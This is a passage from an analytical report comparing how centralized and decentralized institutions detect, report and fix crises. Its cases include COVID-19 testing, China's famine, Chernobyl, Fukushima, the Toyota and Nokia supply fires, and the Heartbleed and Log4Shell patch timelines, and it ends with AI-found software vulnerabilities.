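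In Seattle, Helen Chu's team had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study and had spent weeks asking for permission to test them for the coronavirus. On February 25 the team began without approval, The New York Times reported, and soon found an infected teenager who had not traveled. Regulators told the researchers to stop, partly because their laboratory had no license to diagnose patients. The FDA let other qualified laboratories use their own tests on February 29, 25 days after the emergency declaration, and in those weeks the virus spread through American cities almost undetected.

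South Korean officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station on January 27, when the country had four known cases. They promised quick approval to any firm with a working test and approved the first test on February 4. By mid-March South Korea had tested over 290,000 people and the United States about 60,000, according to a Reuters investigation. South Korea had tested roughly thirty times as many people per capita.

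*Why do democracies respond differently to COVID-19?* explains that some political scientists expect democracies to detect crises sooner because civil society and a free press supply independent information. The American case shows that a central rule can cancel that advantage. The CDC's mistake would otherwise have delayed only its own test, but under the rule it delayed nearly all testing, even though the country had many competent laboratories.

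The rule also had a purpose, because infected people may be sent home after a bad test. On March 16 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without first reviewing them. Dozens of unreliable products reached the market, and the agency tightened its policy on May 4. South Korea avoided both mistakes by checking tests quickly and approving several. Its government was no less centralized than the American one, but it used its authority to involve more organizations.

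### What the cross-country studies found

A few famous emergencies can't show what usually happens, so political scientists compared dozens of governments. They usually measured the time from a country's first confirmed case, or from the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency, until the government adopted a measure. This covers the decision stage but leaves out most of detection and reporting.

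The most direct evidence suggests that centralized states acted faster. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, studied up to 31 European countries in early 2020. They recorded how many confirmed COVID-19 cases each country had when it announced school closures and a national lockdown, and how many days had passed since its first case. Federal states, and states that give more power to their regions, waited until they had more cases. The estimate for regional power was more precise, partly because only four countries counted as federations.

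Governments facing other veto points, such as more coalition parties, minority status or a second legislative chamber, acted about as quickly as the rest. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that ministers concentrated decisions in their own hands early and bypassed their parliaments. Democracies that need months to pass a law can evidently act much faster when nearly everyone accepts that there is an emergency.

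Surprisingly, more effective governments reacted later. A rise of one standard deviation in the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness was associated with almost three times as many confirmed cases at the time of school closures. If cases were doubling every three days, that is a delay of nearly five days. The gap narrowed to about twofold after the researchers accounted for national wealth, hospital capacity and the date of the first case. They suspect that less effective governments acted sooner because they knew their hospitals would not cope, while more effective ones were overconfident.

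Another explanation is that weak governments counted fewer cases. Suppose two countries close their schools on the same day with 1,000 infections each, but one has found 300 of them and the other 100. The second will seem to have acted at a third of the first's caseload. A country that tests little will also find its first case later, which shortens its apparent delay in days. Both measures therefore make governments with poor detection look faster than they were. The finding about federations may have the same problem, since Germany, the largest of them, tested unusually heavily from the start.

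Studies of democracy address a slightly different question, because a democracy can be highly centralized and a dictatorship can leave many decisions to its provinces. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) examined how far COVID-19 had spread when governments closed schools and workplaces, banned public meetings and ordered lockdowns. Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most firmly established democracies were especially slow. But many democracies adopted the same measures once the threat of death was severe enough, and the study could not explain some of the differences among democracies.

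*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers only OECD members, from mid-January to the end of March 2020. Stronger democracies again started later, but they were also more likely to follow nearby countries. Four of the five measures studied spread to about 80% of the members within two weeks in March, although the epidemic was at different stages in different places. That leaves little room for political institutions to explain the timing. It also means that a study of 31 countries covers fewer than 31 independent decisions. If governments copy one another, a mistake by the early movers can spread to the rest, just as an error in a shared test can affect everyone who relies on it.

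The largest of these comparisons, *Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19* (Schmotz and Tansey, 2023), found almost no sign across 3,696 statistical models that less democratic governments were more decisive. It used data on eleven kinds of measure in 186 countries and sorted governments into four types, from liberal democracies to dictatorships without multiparty elections. It judged decisiveness by how soon a government acted after January 30, 2020, and how strict it was. Differences that appeared in simple comparisons mostly vanished when the study controlled for factors such as wealth and the number of infections. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* lists a study of 152 countries by Chen and colleagues (2021) that also found no significant link between democracy and speed.

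These results conflict because poor, unprepared and undemocratic countries are often the same countries, and a sample this small can hardly separate the causes. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* reports that countries with above-median scores for health preparedness took an average of 22 days after their first case to act, compared with 10 days for the others. Preparing for a pandemic is unlikely to make a government slow, so a similar gap between freer and less free countries is weak evidence that freedom does.

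Official figures can also undercount an outbreak. In April 2020 Wuhan raised its Covid death toll by half, from 2,579 to 3,869. If a government punishes doctors for reporting cases, it will look as if it acted when it had few. A government can also order measures early without enforcing them. McMann and Tisch found that democracies prevented more Covid deaths per person than other regimes after controlling for other factors, and they traced the difference to corruption, which undermined infection control and treatment. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* found that a state's capacity explained deaths better than its accountability to citizens. In both studies, how well a state carried out its measures seems to have mattered more than who had the authority to order them.

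### Famine, radiation and emergency powers

Older disasters give more support to the idea that reporting is slow in centralized states. The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the 1980s that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Newspapers tell the government and the public that people are going hungry, and elections give ministers a reason to respond. India had repeated famines under British rule but no major one after independence in 1947. China, which had neither a free press nor opposition parties, lost between 16 million and 45 million people in a famine from 1959 to 1961.

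Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961*, showed that rural China had enough food on average to avoid mass starvation. Mortality was higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the normal pattern. They blamed the grain collection system, in which the government set each region's quota in advance from its expected harvest, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

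Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year, and two regions of equal population expect to produce 300 and 220 kilograms per person. The government plans to take the surpluses of 100 and 20. Bad weather then cuts both harvests by a fifth, to 240 and 176. If the quotas stay the same, people in the richer region keep 140 kilograms each and people in the poorer one keep 156. Both regions starve, the richer one more severely, even though the combined harvest averages 208 kilograms per person, enough to feed everyone. To prevent this, the planners would only need to learn about the weather and return enough of the grain.

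Meng and colleagues attributed roughly a third to two fifths of the famine deaths to this rigidity. Politics made the famine worse. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the government's policies in the summer of 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and began a campaign against other critics. The campaign frightened the officials who could have reported the truth. Large-scale relief came only in 1961.

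Sen's argument has limits. He and Jean Drèze pointed out in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine did, because chronic malnutrition rarely makes the news. Critics also cite the food crises in democratic Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. A free press seems to work best against dangers that are sudden and easy to photograph.

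After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government evacuated people quickly once it started, but it was slow to start and slow to warn the public. Reactor 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. The evacuation of Pripyat, the nearby town where the workers lived, began at 2 p.m. the next day, over 36 hours later. It then took only a few hours, because the government had sent more than a thousand buses for nearly 50,000 people. The Soviet Union told the public nothing until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation that morning. Kyiv held its May Day parade as usual. Children went on drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, although an early public warning would not have required the transport that an evacuation did. The contaminated milk later caused a large share of the more than 6,000 thyroid cancers that a United Nations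 scientific committee counted among people exposed as children or teenagers.

A democracy was no quicker than the Soviet Union to tell people to leave after a nuclear accident. When the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, the governor waited about 56 hours before advising pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. The accident released far less radiation than Chernobyl, and the company and federal regulators gave him conflicting advice. But reporters were at the site on the first day, and about 140,000 people left on their own.

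Pluralist states usually centralize temporarily through emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested whether constitutions that grant more emergency powers save lives. They scored how easily a government could declare an emergency and what it gained by doing so, such as the power to suspend rights, seize property, censor the media or dissolve parliament. They compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected.

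In Bjørnskov and Voigt's study, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. The ease of declaring an emergency made no difference overall. They suggest that governments use the extra powers for their own purposes instead of for relief. That is possible, but the link was no stronger when a government had actually declared an emergency, so the constitutional powers may partly reflect some other difference between the countries. The study also measures deaths rather than response speed. It gives reason to doubt that emergency powers help, but it doesn't prove that they cause deaths.

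### The pattern by stage

Centralized states did best at carrying out decisions. Closing Wuhan and emptying Pripyat each took hours, because one authority controlled the roads and the buses. Separate authorities can also act quickly within their own territory. Six counties around San Francisco Bay ordered their residents to stay home on March 16, 2020, three days before California did, but the federal government never issued a national order. That left large parts of the country open, which is the kind of gap that defenders of central authority worry about.

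Centralized states may have made decisions a few days sooner. The evidence comes mainly from Europe, and the global studies disagree. In the spring of 2020, infections could double in a few days, so even a small advantage is worth having. The advantage applies only to a government that already knows about the danger.

Centralized states lagged most in reporting emergencies. Reporting took weeks in Wuhan and more than a year in the famine. Local people usually noticed the danger early under either system, but in centralized states they had more to fear from saying so. The main exception among pluralist states is the United States, where regulators blocked the tests that would have found the virus. Vietnam is an exception among one-party states. It restricted travel from Wuhan and traced contacts early, and it reported no Covid death until July 31, 2020. It had an advantage because the first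 warning came from abroad, so no Vietnamese official had to deliver it.

Almost all governments were slow to correct mistakes during emergencies, and the differences between them appeared afterwards. South Korea introduced COVID-19 tests quickly in 2020 because of changes it made after an earlier failure. When Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) reached the country in 2015, the government refused for more than two weeks to name the hospitals where it was spreading, and 38 people died. The public was furious, and legislators then gave regulators the power to approve new tests in an emergency. China also changed its disease-reporting system after SARS, but hospitals in Wuhan still waited for permission to use it.

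## Did centrally run firms do better in sudden crises?

Comparisons between governments rely on a few dozen states that often copied one another. Studies of companies can draw on thousands of cases, and economists can check how each company divided decision-making power before a crisis began. The best study of this kind covers the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009.

### Plant managers in the Great Recession

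In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared firms that left decisions to their plant managers with firms whose headquarters kept control. They used US government data on individual establishments and the World Management Survey, which covers manufacturers in ten OECD countries. The survey's interviewers ask how much a plant manager may spend on equipment without approval, and who decides on hiring, new products and marketing. Firms that leave more to the manager count as more decentralized. The measure predates the recession, so it does not reflect changes that firms made because they were in trouble.

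Aghion and colleagues tested two views. Centralists expect headquarters to do better in bad times, because someone has to make painful decisions and few managers will propose closing their own plant. Localists expect the opposite, because a manager's knowledge of nearby customers and suppliers matters more when conditions change quickly.

In the industries that the recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more beforehand did better than centralized ones and were more likely to survive. Those industries were identified by how far exports fell and by whether the goods were durable, since people can put off buying a car more easily than buying food. An earlier version of the paper, *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times* (2017), estimated that differences in decentralization account for about 15% of the differences between countries' economic growth after the crisis,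 or about 0.3 of a percentage point if one country grew two points faster than another.

A made-up example shows why turbulence might matter. Suppose that in a calm year, demand at a firm's plants changes by between −2% and +2%. If headquarters orders every plant to keep output the same, it misses the right level by one percentage point on average. In a recession the changes range from −40% to zero, and a uniform 20% cut ordered by headquarters misses by ten points on average. A manager who knows the local demand but always makes 5% too much misses by five points in both years. Headquarters should therefore decide in the calm year and the manager in the recession. This is the same trade-off as in the delegation models, but with turbulence varying.

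Aghion and colleagues also considered other explanations. Fear of bankruptcy might have made managers work harder for the firm's interests, making them safer to trust, or the cost of coordinating plants might have changed. Neither explained the result. When they measured turbulence directly, by how quickly products came and went and how much share prices moved, the localist view still fit the data better.

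They caution that decentralization is the wrong choice in many environments. The study also measures performance over a long recession, so it can't show who reacts best within a day. The plant managers all worked for a headquarters that could overrule or dismiss them, so the finding is better evidence that a central authority should delegate than that there should be none.

### Sixty-two firms and one brake part

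On Saturday, February 1, 1997, a fire broke out at Aisin Seiki's factory in Kariya, Japan. The factory was Toyota's only source of P-valves, a brake part about the size of a pack of cigarettes, and made 32,500 a day for Toyota and several other carmakers. Toyota had about two days' worth in stock. Replacing some of the burned machines could take months. By Tuesday, nearly all of Toyota's assembly lines had stopped.

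In *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) reconstructed the recovery from interviews at six of the companies involved. Aisin set up an emergency unit at 5:30 a.m., while the valve lines were still burning, and by Sunday it was faxing design drawings to other firms. Sixty-two firms agreed to make valves, including Toyota itself. Most had never made this part, and one, the sewing-machine maker Brother Industries, had never made any car part. About 150 more firms helped indirectly, many by finding machine tools, some straight from showrooms.

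Aisin could not tell the volunteer firms how to do the work, because its know-how applied to the special machines it had lost and they had only general-purpose ones. Aisin also installed 250 extra telephones and 300 mobile phones but still could not handle all the calls. So each firm worked out its own method. Taiho Kogyo used two drills where Toyota used one, and a workshop with six employees made its own drills.

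| Firm | Employees | Days from fire to first sample |
|---|---|---|
| Koritsu Sangyo | 320 | 2 |
| Denso | 56,500 | 4 |
| Toyota | 69,000 | 4 |
| Taiho Kogyo | 1,350 | 4 |
| Three workshops hired by Kayaba | 16, 110 and 6 | 5, 6 and 7 |

The quickest firm was a small supplier that had sent staff to Aisin for training for years and needed little explanation. Toyota's first plant reopened on Thursday, and by the following Monday all its plants were producing close to normal numbers of cars. A week after that, Aisin was still making less than a tenth of the valves. Its share reached 60% only on March 14, six weeks after the fire. If Toyota had relied on Aisin alone, it would probably have lost weeks of production instead of days.

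Aisin and Toyota still handled many tasks centrally. Aisin asked its customers which of more than 100 types of valve they needed first, held meetings where firms shared solutions, and assembled and inspected the finished valves. Toyota sent at least 300 people to help and pressed Denso to raise its output from 1,600 valves a day to 2,200. Nobody negotiated payment beforehand. Aisin later agreed to reimburse the firms' direct costs, and Toyota paid its main suppliers more than 15 billion yen as a further reward.

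The volunteers weren't entirely free to refuse. Most suppliers were losing millions of yen every day that Toyota's plants stayed shut, and a firm that turned Aisin down might have lost future orders. Toyota had also created the danger by buying a vital part from a single factory, much as CrowdStrike's customers all depended on the same file.

### One chip plant and two customers

Nokia's response to a fire three years later better supports the case for a strong center. On March 17, 2000, lightning hit a power line in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and the surge started a fire at a Philips chip plant. Staff put it out before the fire brigade arrived, according to Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, but it had damaged millions of chips. Nokia and Ericsson together bought 40% of the plant's output, and both were about to launch phones that needed its chips.

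Walker and Wilson's case study for the Kellogg School of Management says that Nokia had a crisis plan ready and that the news spread quickly up its chain of command. According to the blog Logistics Matters (2020), one team redesigned some of the chips so that other plants could make them, and another looked for new manufacturers. Two existing suppliers responded within five days. Walker and Wilson write that Nokia lost no production, while *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown* says that it suffered little and credits Nokia's habit of buying from several suppliers.

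The junior technician at Ericsson who heard about the fire did not tell his supervisors until early April, about two weeks later. According to Logistics Matters, the company began to see at the end of March how serious the problem was, and was slow to act even then. By that time it had few options left.

Both companies had a hierarchy, so the comparison does not show that hierarchies are fast. Nokia gained its lead at the reporting stage, because bad news reached people who could act on it. Its managers could then move orders between suppliers on different continents, which no single factory could do. But Nokia rescued only itself, whereas an authority in charge of both companies could have shared out the remaining chips. If that authority had relied on Ericsson's technician, though, it would have learned of the fire no sooner than his bosses did.

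### More summits and more deaths

Mountaineering puts small teams under the kind of pressure that companies seldom face. *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) analyzed 5,104 Himalayan expeditions between 1905 and 2012, with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries (dates from Nestler, *f (Expedition Leader) = Authority + Open Ear*). Expeditions from countries whose cultures value hierarchy more highly got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died.

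The pattern held after Anicich and his co-authors controlled for the environment, attitudes to risk, and differences between expeditions and countries. It did not appear among solo climbers, which suggests that it comes from how teams work together and not from national attitudes to danger. In a separate experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a team with a hierarchical culture to coordinate better, but they also expected its members to share less information and feel less safe speaking up.

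That would explain the deaths if junior climbers noticed bad weather or a failing colleague and kept quiet, but the experiment recorded only what climbers expected. The study also uses an expedition's country as a stand-in for its leadership style, so its data can't distinguish a domineering leader from a consultative one from the same country.

The business professor Michael Roberto (2015) objects to counting summits as successes, because many climbers die on the way down. He argues that hierarchy may have put more people in danger. In a summary by the business school INSEAD, Swaab advises keeping the leader but making sure that lower-ranking members can speak. He notes that some surgical teams put a nurse in charge of the safety checklist for this reason.

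### The order that a plant manager ignored

The tsunami of March 11, 2011, knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. By the next day, staff were using fire engines to pump fresh water into reactor 1, and the water was running low. At 5:55 p.m. the industry minister ordered the plant's owner, TEPCO, to fill the reactor with seawater. An explosion had wrecked the hoses that afternoon, so the seawater pumping didn't start until 7:04 p.m.

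In Tokyo, Prime Minister Naoto Kan was still asking whether seawater might set off a new nuclear chain reaction. According to the Investigation Committee's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the Japanese government's inquiry, officials in the basement of Kan's office heard that pumping had begun, but the news did not reach the fifth floor, where he was meeting advisers. One adviser, a senior TEPCO official named Takekuro, telephoned the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and learned that the seawater was already flowing. He asked Yoshida to stop until Kan had approved it, and TEPCO's headquarters agreed that Yoshida had to stop.

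Yoshida called over the man in charge of the pumping and quietly told him to ignore the order he was about to give. He then ordered a halt loudly enough for the whole room to hear. Kan approved the use of seawater soon afterwards, and at 8:20 p.m. Yoshida ordered the pumping to resume, although it had never stopped.

Nobody in the government had ordered a halt. Takekuro and headquarters had turned the prime minister's questions into an instruction because they feared upsetting an office whose help they would need later. According to TEPCO's own 2012 account, its rules gave Yoshida, as superintendent, authority over emergency measures and gave headquarters a supporting role. TEPCO concluded that headquarters had confused the work at the plant by putting an outsider's opinion above his.

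His disobedience preserved about 55 minutes of pumping, though he could not have known that the ordered halt would be so short. It also left everyone above him with a false record. On May 21 TEPCO announced that it had stopped the seawater for almost an hour, and the press reported that Kan had ordered this and might have made the accident worse. The Japan Times' *Tepco now says reactor seawater injection wasn't halted* (2011) reports that TEPCO corrected itself five days later, which was 75 days after he disobeyed the order.

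Elsewhere in the plant, local staff did much worse. At 5:12 p.m. on March 11, Yoshida told them to look into using fire engines, but the plant's emergency plan didn't assign the job to any team, and nobody took it on until about 2 a.m. Steady pumping began more than 14 hours after reactor 1 lost its cooling. The Investigation Committee also blames a mistaken belief, held for hours by both the plant's command center and headquarters, that an emergency cooling system was working.

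The following night, the crew of reactor 3 shut down a cooling pump they feared was about to break. They planned to lower the pressure in the reactor and switch to a weaker pump, but the valve would not open, and they couldn't restart the first pump. Yoshida heard about it more than an hour later. A manager then misheard the Japanese word for "manually" as "automatically," so both command centers believed the pump had failed by itself. Reactor 3 went without water for over six hours, according to the Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*. At Fukushima Daini, a nearby TEPCO plant that the tsunami also hit, staff made sure the alternative worked before switching.

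TEPCO defends the crew, saying that the shift supervisor had the authority to stop the pump and that the late report made no difference because work on other ways to cool the reactor was already under way. Even so, the crew were on the spot just as Yoshida was, and their judgment was wrong. Their mistake is evidence against concluding from his case that the person nearest the danger knows best.

### When the center helped

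These cases differ partly in who had the useful knowledge. After the Philips fire, the remedy was spare capacity in other companies' factories, and a head office could see more of those factories than any plant manager could. The Great Recession was a shared shock, but it affected each plant differently, so the plant manager often knew more. At Fukushima, people at the site usually had better information than people in Tokyo, though neither had enough.

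They also differ in how well people understood the task. Everyone knew what a finished P-valve had to look like, so one company could supply the drawings and inspect the results. But nobody knew how to make one without the special machines, so it helped to have dozens of firms try different methods at once. The climbing results fit this if hierarchy helps a team carry out a plan and discourages members from saying the plan has become dangerous. This agrees with the laboratory finding that central hubs do well on simple tasks and networks on complex ones.

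Incentives also mattered. The firms that volunteered to help Aisin were all losing money until the valves arrived, whereas Nokia had nothing to gain by leaving chips for Ericsson. AI developers facing a common attacker would also have reason to help each other, but if one had to withdraw a dangerous model, its rivals would gain customers and have little reason to help it recover.

### From firms to governments

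Most of this evidence compares one kind of hierarchy with another. Only the Aisin recovery involved many separate companies, and Toyota's buying power backed it. The evidence from firms is therefore more useful for deciding how a government should run an agency than whether it should have one.

Companies also find out sooner than governments when they have responded badly. When a rival was selling phones that Ericsson could not make, Ericsson's managers could see this in their sales figures. A national AI authority would have no competitor whose faster response showed that its own was slow, unless the country kept other bodies able to act. A company can judge its response by output or profit, but a government has to weigh deaths, rights and money against one another, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

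The crises also called for different action than an AI emergency probably would. Toyota's suppliers, Nokia's buyers and Fukushima's crews were trying to keep something running, which meant finding parts, tools or water. The response to an AI emergency would more likely start with switching something off, so the company evidence is more relevant to the work that follows, when engineers have to find the fault and the model's customers have to manage without it.

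## How quickly were Heartbleed and Log4Shell repaired?

Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, and Log4Shell, discovered in 2021, were flaws in free software that much of the internet relied on. No authority had power over all the affected machines, and each owner had to install a corrected version, known as a patch. These repairs are among the best documented in software, and researchers and investigators recorded enough dates to time each stage of the response.

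### Two weeks for most servers, years for the rest

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Its heartbeat feature let a visitor's computer check that a server was still there by sending a short message, stating its length, and receiving a copy. The server did not check the stated length, so anyone who sent one word and claimed it was 64 kilobytes long got back the word plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret key.

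OpenSSL first released the flawed code in March 2012, and nobody reported it for two years. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, gives a timeline of the discovery and repair. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on March 21, 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day but waited 11 days to tell the OpenSSL team. On April 2 the security firm Codenomicon found the same flaw independently. The next day it told Finland's cybersecurity center, which told OpenSSL four days later. The OpenSSL team released a patch on April 7, once it knew that two groups had found the flaw.

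The private company and the state agency were both slow to pass on the news, and some organizations heard before others. CloudFlare, a large internet company, learned of Google's discovery before OpenSSL did. Red Hat and Debian, which distribute widely used versions of the Linux operating system, had less than a day's notice, and Ubuntu had none. The first attack the researchers found in their traffic records came 21.5 hours after the announcement.

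At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. Five were still vulnerable 22 hours after its disclosure, and none were after two days. Smaller sites took longer. Among the million most popular sites, between 24% and 55% of those using encryption were vulnerable at first. That share was 11.5% after two days and 3.1% after eight weeks, with most of the drop from 11.5% to 3.1% coming in the first two weeks.

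Ten networks, most of them belonging to web hosting companies, held 57% of the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed on April 9. Two weeks later a few of these companies patched many of their machines, and the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. Central control of many machines let the companies repair them very quickly once they began, but it had also left all those machines vulnerable until then.

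Patching a server did not fully repair the damage from Heartbleed, because a thief who had already copied the server's secret key could still impersonate the website. The site's owner also needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. One in seven of those that did kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that even among vulnerable certificates with the strictest identity checks, 67% had not been replaced and 88% had not been canceled weeks later.

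Durumeric and colleagues, who had no power to order repairs, also tested whether a warning would help. Three weeks after the announcement, they found contacts for networks that still had vulnerable servers, randomly split them into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts who had received the email had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the others. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed. The most common reasons they gave for still having vulnerable servers were that they did not control the servers directly or that their own scans had missed them. The experiment left out printers, cameras and similar devices, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines and which many owners probably could not patch.

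Browser makers can now act much faster against a bad certificate. In October 2026 a researcher proved that anyone could work out eight secret keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for websites' identities. One of the keys was the number 4. Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours of the report and Mozilla within three, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). But the keys had been guessable for 18 months, and other software that trusts the certificates will take far longer to fix.

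### Log4Shell and its four patches

Log4j is a free component that records what happens inside other programs. Volunteers at the nonprofit Apache Software Foundation maintain it. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let Log4j fetch data from addresses in the text it was recording. An attacker could type an address into a login form, for example, and if the server recorded the text, Log4j might fetch and run the attacker's code.

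The main account of the response to Log4Shell is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel President Biden set up to study major cyber incidents.

| Date | Event | Days since the private report |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, emails Apache about the flaw | 0 |
| December 5 | Apache adds a fix to its publicly visible code | 11 |
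| December 9 | A Chinese security firm posts a partly hidden picture of an attack | 15 |
| December 10 | Apache releases version 2.15.0 | 16 |
| December 14 | Another serious flaw appears, which version 2.16.0 fixes | 20 |
| December 18 | A third flaw appears, which version 2.17.0 fixes | 24 |
| December 28 | A fourth flaw appears, which version 2.17.1 fixes | 34 |

Outside pressure sped up both releases. OpenSSL acted when it learned of the rediscovery, and Apache released its fix earlier than planned after the Alibaba engineer told it about the Chinese post. But Apache's volunteers work in public, and the Cyber Safety Review Board suspects, but could not confirm, that the security firm learned of the flaw by studying the unfinished release. Attackers could have done the same. A leak also sped up a release in November 2026, when researchers announced a Java flaw ahead of schedule because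 news of it had escaped. Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon, Hackaday reported.

Anyone who installed the first Log4j patch at once had to patch again three times in 18 days to stay up to date. Many system owners could not start because they did not know which of their programs contained Log4j, and Apache had no list of its users. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about a year's work for 16 people. Researchers, companies and agencies published so much advice that defenders struggled to tell what to trust.

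By July 2022 the board knew of no major attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it noted that no one collects complete data on break-ins. It called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. Two years after the first patch, the security firm Veracode found a version of Log4j vulnerable to Log4Shell in 2.8% of the applications it examined.

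### Why China punished Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba told China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about the flaw on December 13, 19 days after its engineer had told Apache. Under a rule issued in July 2021, companies must report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days. Alibaba's products contained Log4j, so the Cyber Safety Review Board counted its report as 17 days late. On December 22, Chinese and Western media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats, for not reporting the flaw promptly.

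The board could not verify that reason. The ministry gave no public explanation, and an embassy official read the board a statement calling Alibaba's work in finding the flaw and reporting it to the software's providers "worthy of recognition." But engineers elsewhere in China would have seen the news reports, whatever the ministry's reason.

The rule doesn't forbid telling the people who can write a patch, and a government that hears early could warn hospitals and power companies. But the ministry issued its public alert four days after it heard about Log4Shell, a week after Apache's patch. The board worried that Chinese intelligence agencies could use a flaw they learned about through the rule before anyone had fixed it. A researcher who feared punishment might also report to the ministry first and wait for permission before writing to the software's maintainers, as most of the doctors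 in Wuhan waited when they faced a similar choice. If the Alibaba engineer had done that, Apache might have started work later.

### Orders, deadlines and a shared list

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give civilian federal agencies binding orders about their own computers, but it cannot order private companies to patch theirs. On November 3, 2021, five weeks before the Log4j announcement, it created a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using and required federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline. It added Log4Shell to the list on December 10, the day of the first patch. This was close to a pre-set trigger, because CISA needed no new legal order to make agencies follow the list. A week later, it issued an emergency directive that gave agencies two weeks to deal with Log4j.

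Despite the directive, at least one federal agency left a server unpatched. Hackers working for Iran used Log4Shell to enter the agency through that server in February 2022, CISA and the FBI disclosed that November.

Evidence on the list as a whole is more favorable. The security-ratings firm Bitsight found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organizations worldwide took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on the list and 621 days to fix one that was not. Federal agencies were over 50% more likely than other organizations to meet CISA's deadlines. By CISA's own count in 2023, the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% in federal agencies and by 31% in the local governments and infrastructure companies that it monitors.

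These comparisons do not isolate the effect of an order. Owners would probably fix the listed flaws sooner anyway, because attackers are already using them. But federal agencies and other organizations see the same list, so the gap between them suggests that a binding deadline speeds repairs more than the list alone, though it could also reflect the extra money and attention that federal agencies receive. A median of 174 days is slow, and it shows that a warning achieves little when nobody has to act on it.

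CISA, which has expertise but few powers over companies, also helped without giving orders. It set up a public web page where researchers, companies and the Dutch government's cybersecurity center listed affected products, and most of those the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed valued CISA's guidance. Some social media posts were faster, but readers could not tell which were reliable. On January 4, 2022, the Federal Trade Commission, which has less expertise than CISA but more legal power, warned companies that it might take legal action if they left customers' data exposed. The board heard anecdotally that this warning prompted many repairs.

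The system also depends on a common name for each flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program assigns these names so that a researcher in Finland and a hospital in Ohio know they are discussing the same thing. The nonprofit MITRE runs it with money from CISA. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it for 11 months just before it lapsed. Had it lapsed, existing records would have survived, and many organizations, including Apache, could still have assigned CVE numbers to flaws in their own software, but new records would soon have become unreliable. Some members of the program's board announced a foundation to run it independently of any one government, and the European Union opened its own database the following month. Having several registries would remove the single point of failure but might give one flaw several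 names.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds details such as severity to CVE records. It processed a record of about 42,000 in 2025, but Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that it can no longer keep up and now gives priority to flaws that attackers are using or that affect government and critical software. By mid-November 2026, there were roughly 95,000 new records for the year, according to Hackaday. That is about 300 a day, compared with the 115 or so a day that NIST processed in 2025. Only about 200 of the 95,000 were on CISA's list, so an overloaded administrator can at least start there.

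### When AI finds flaws in bulk

AI is a major cause of the flood. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to search free software that volunteers maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the project's public totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

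| Flaws in free software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

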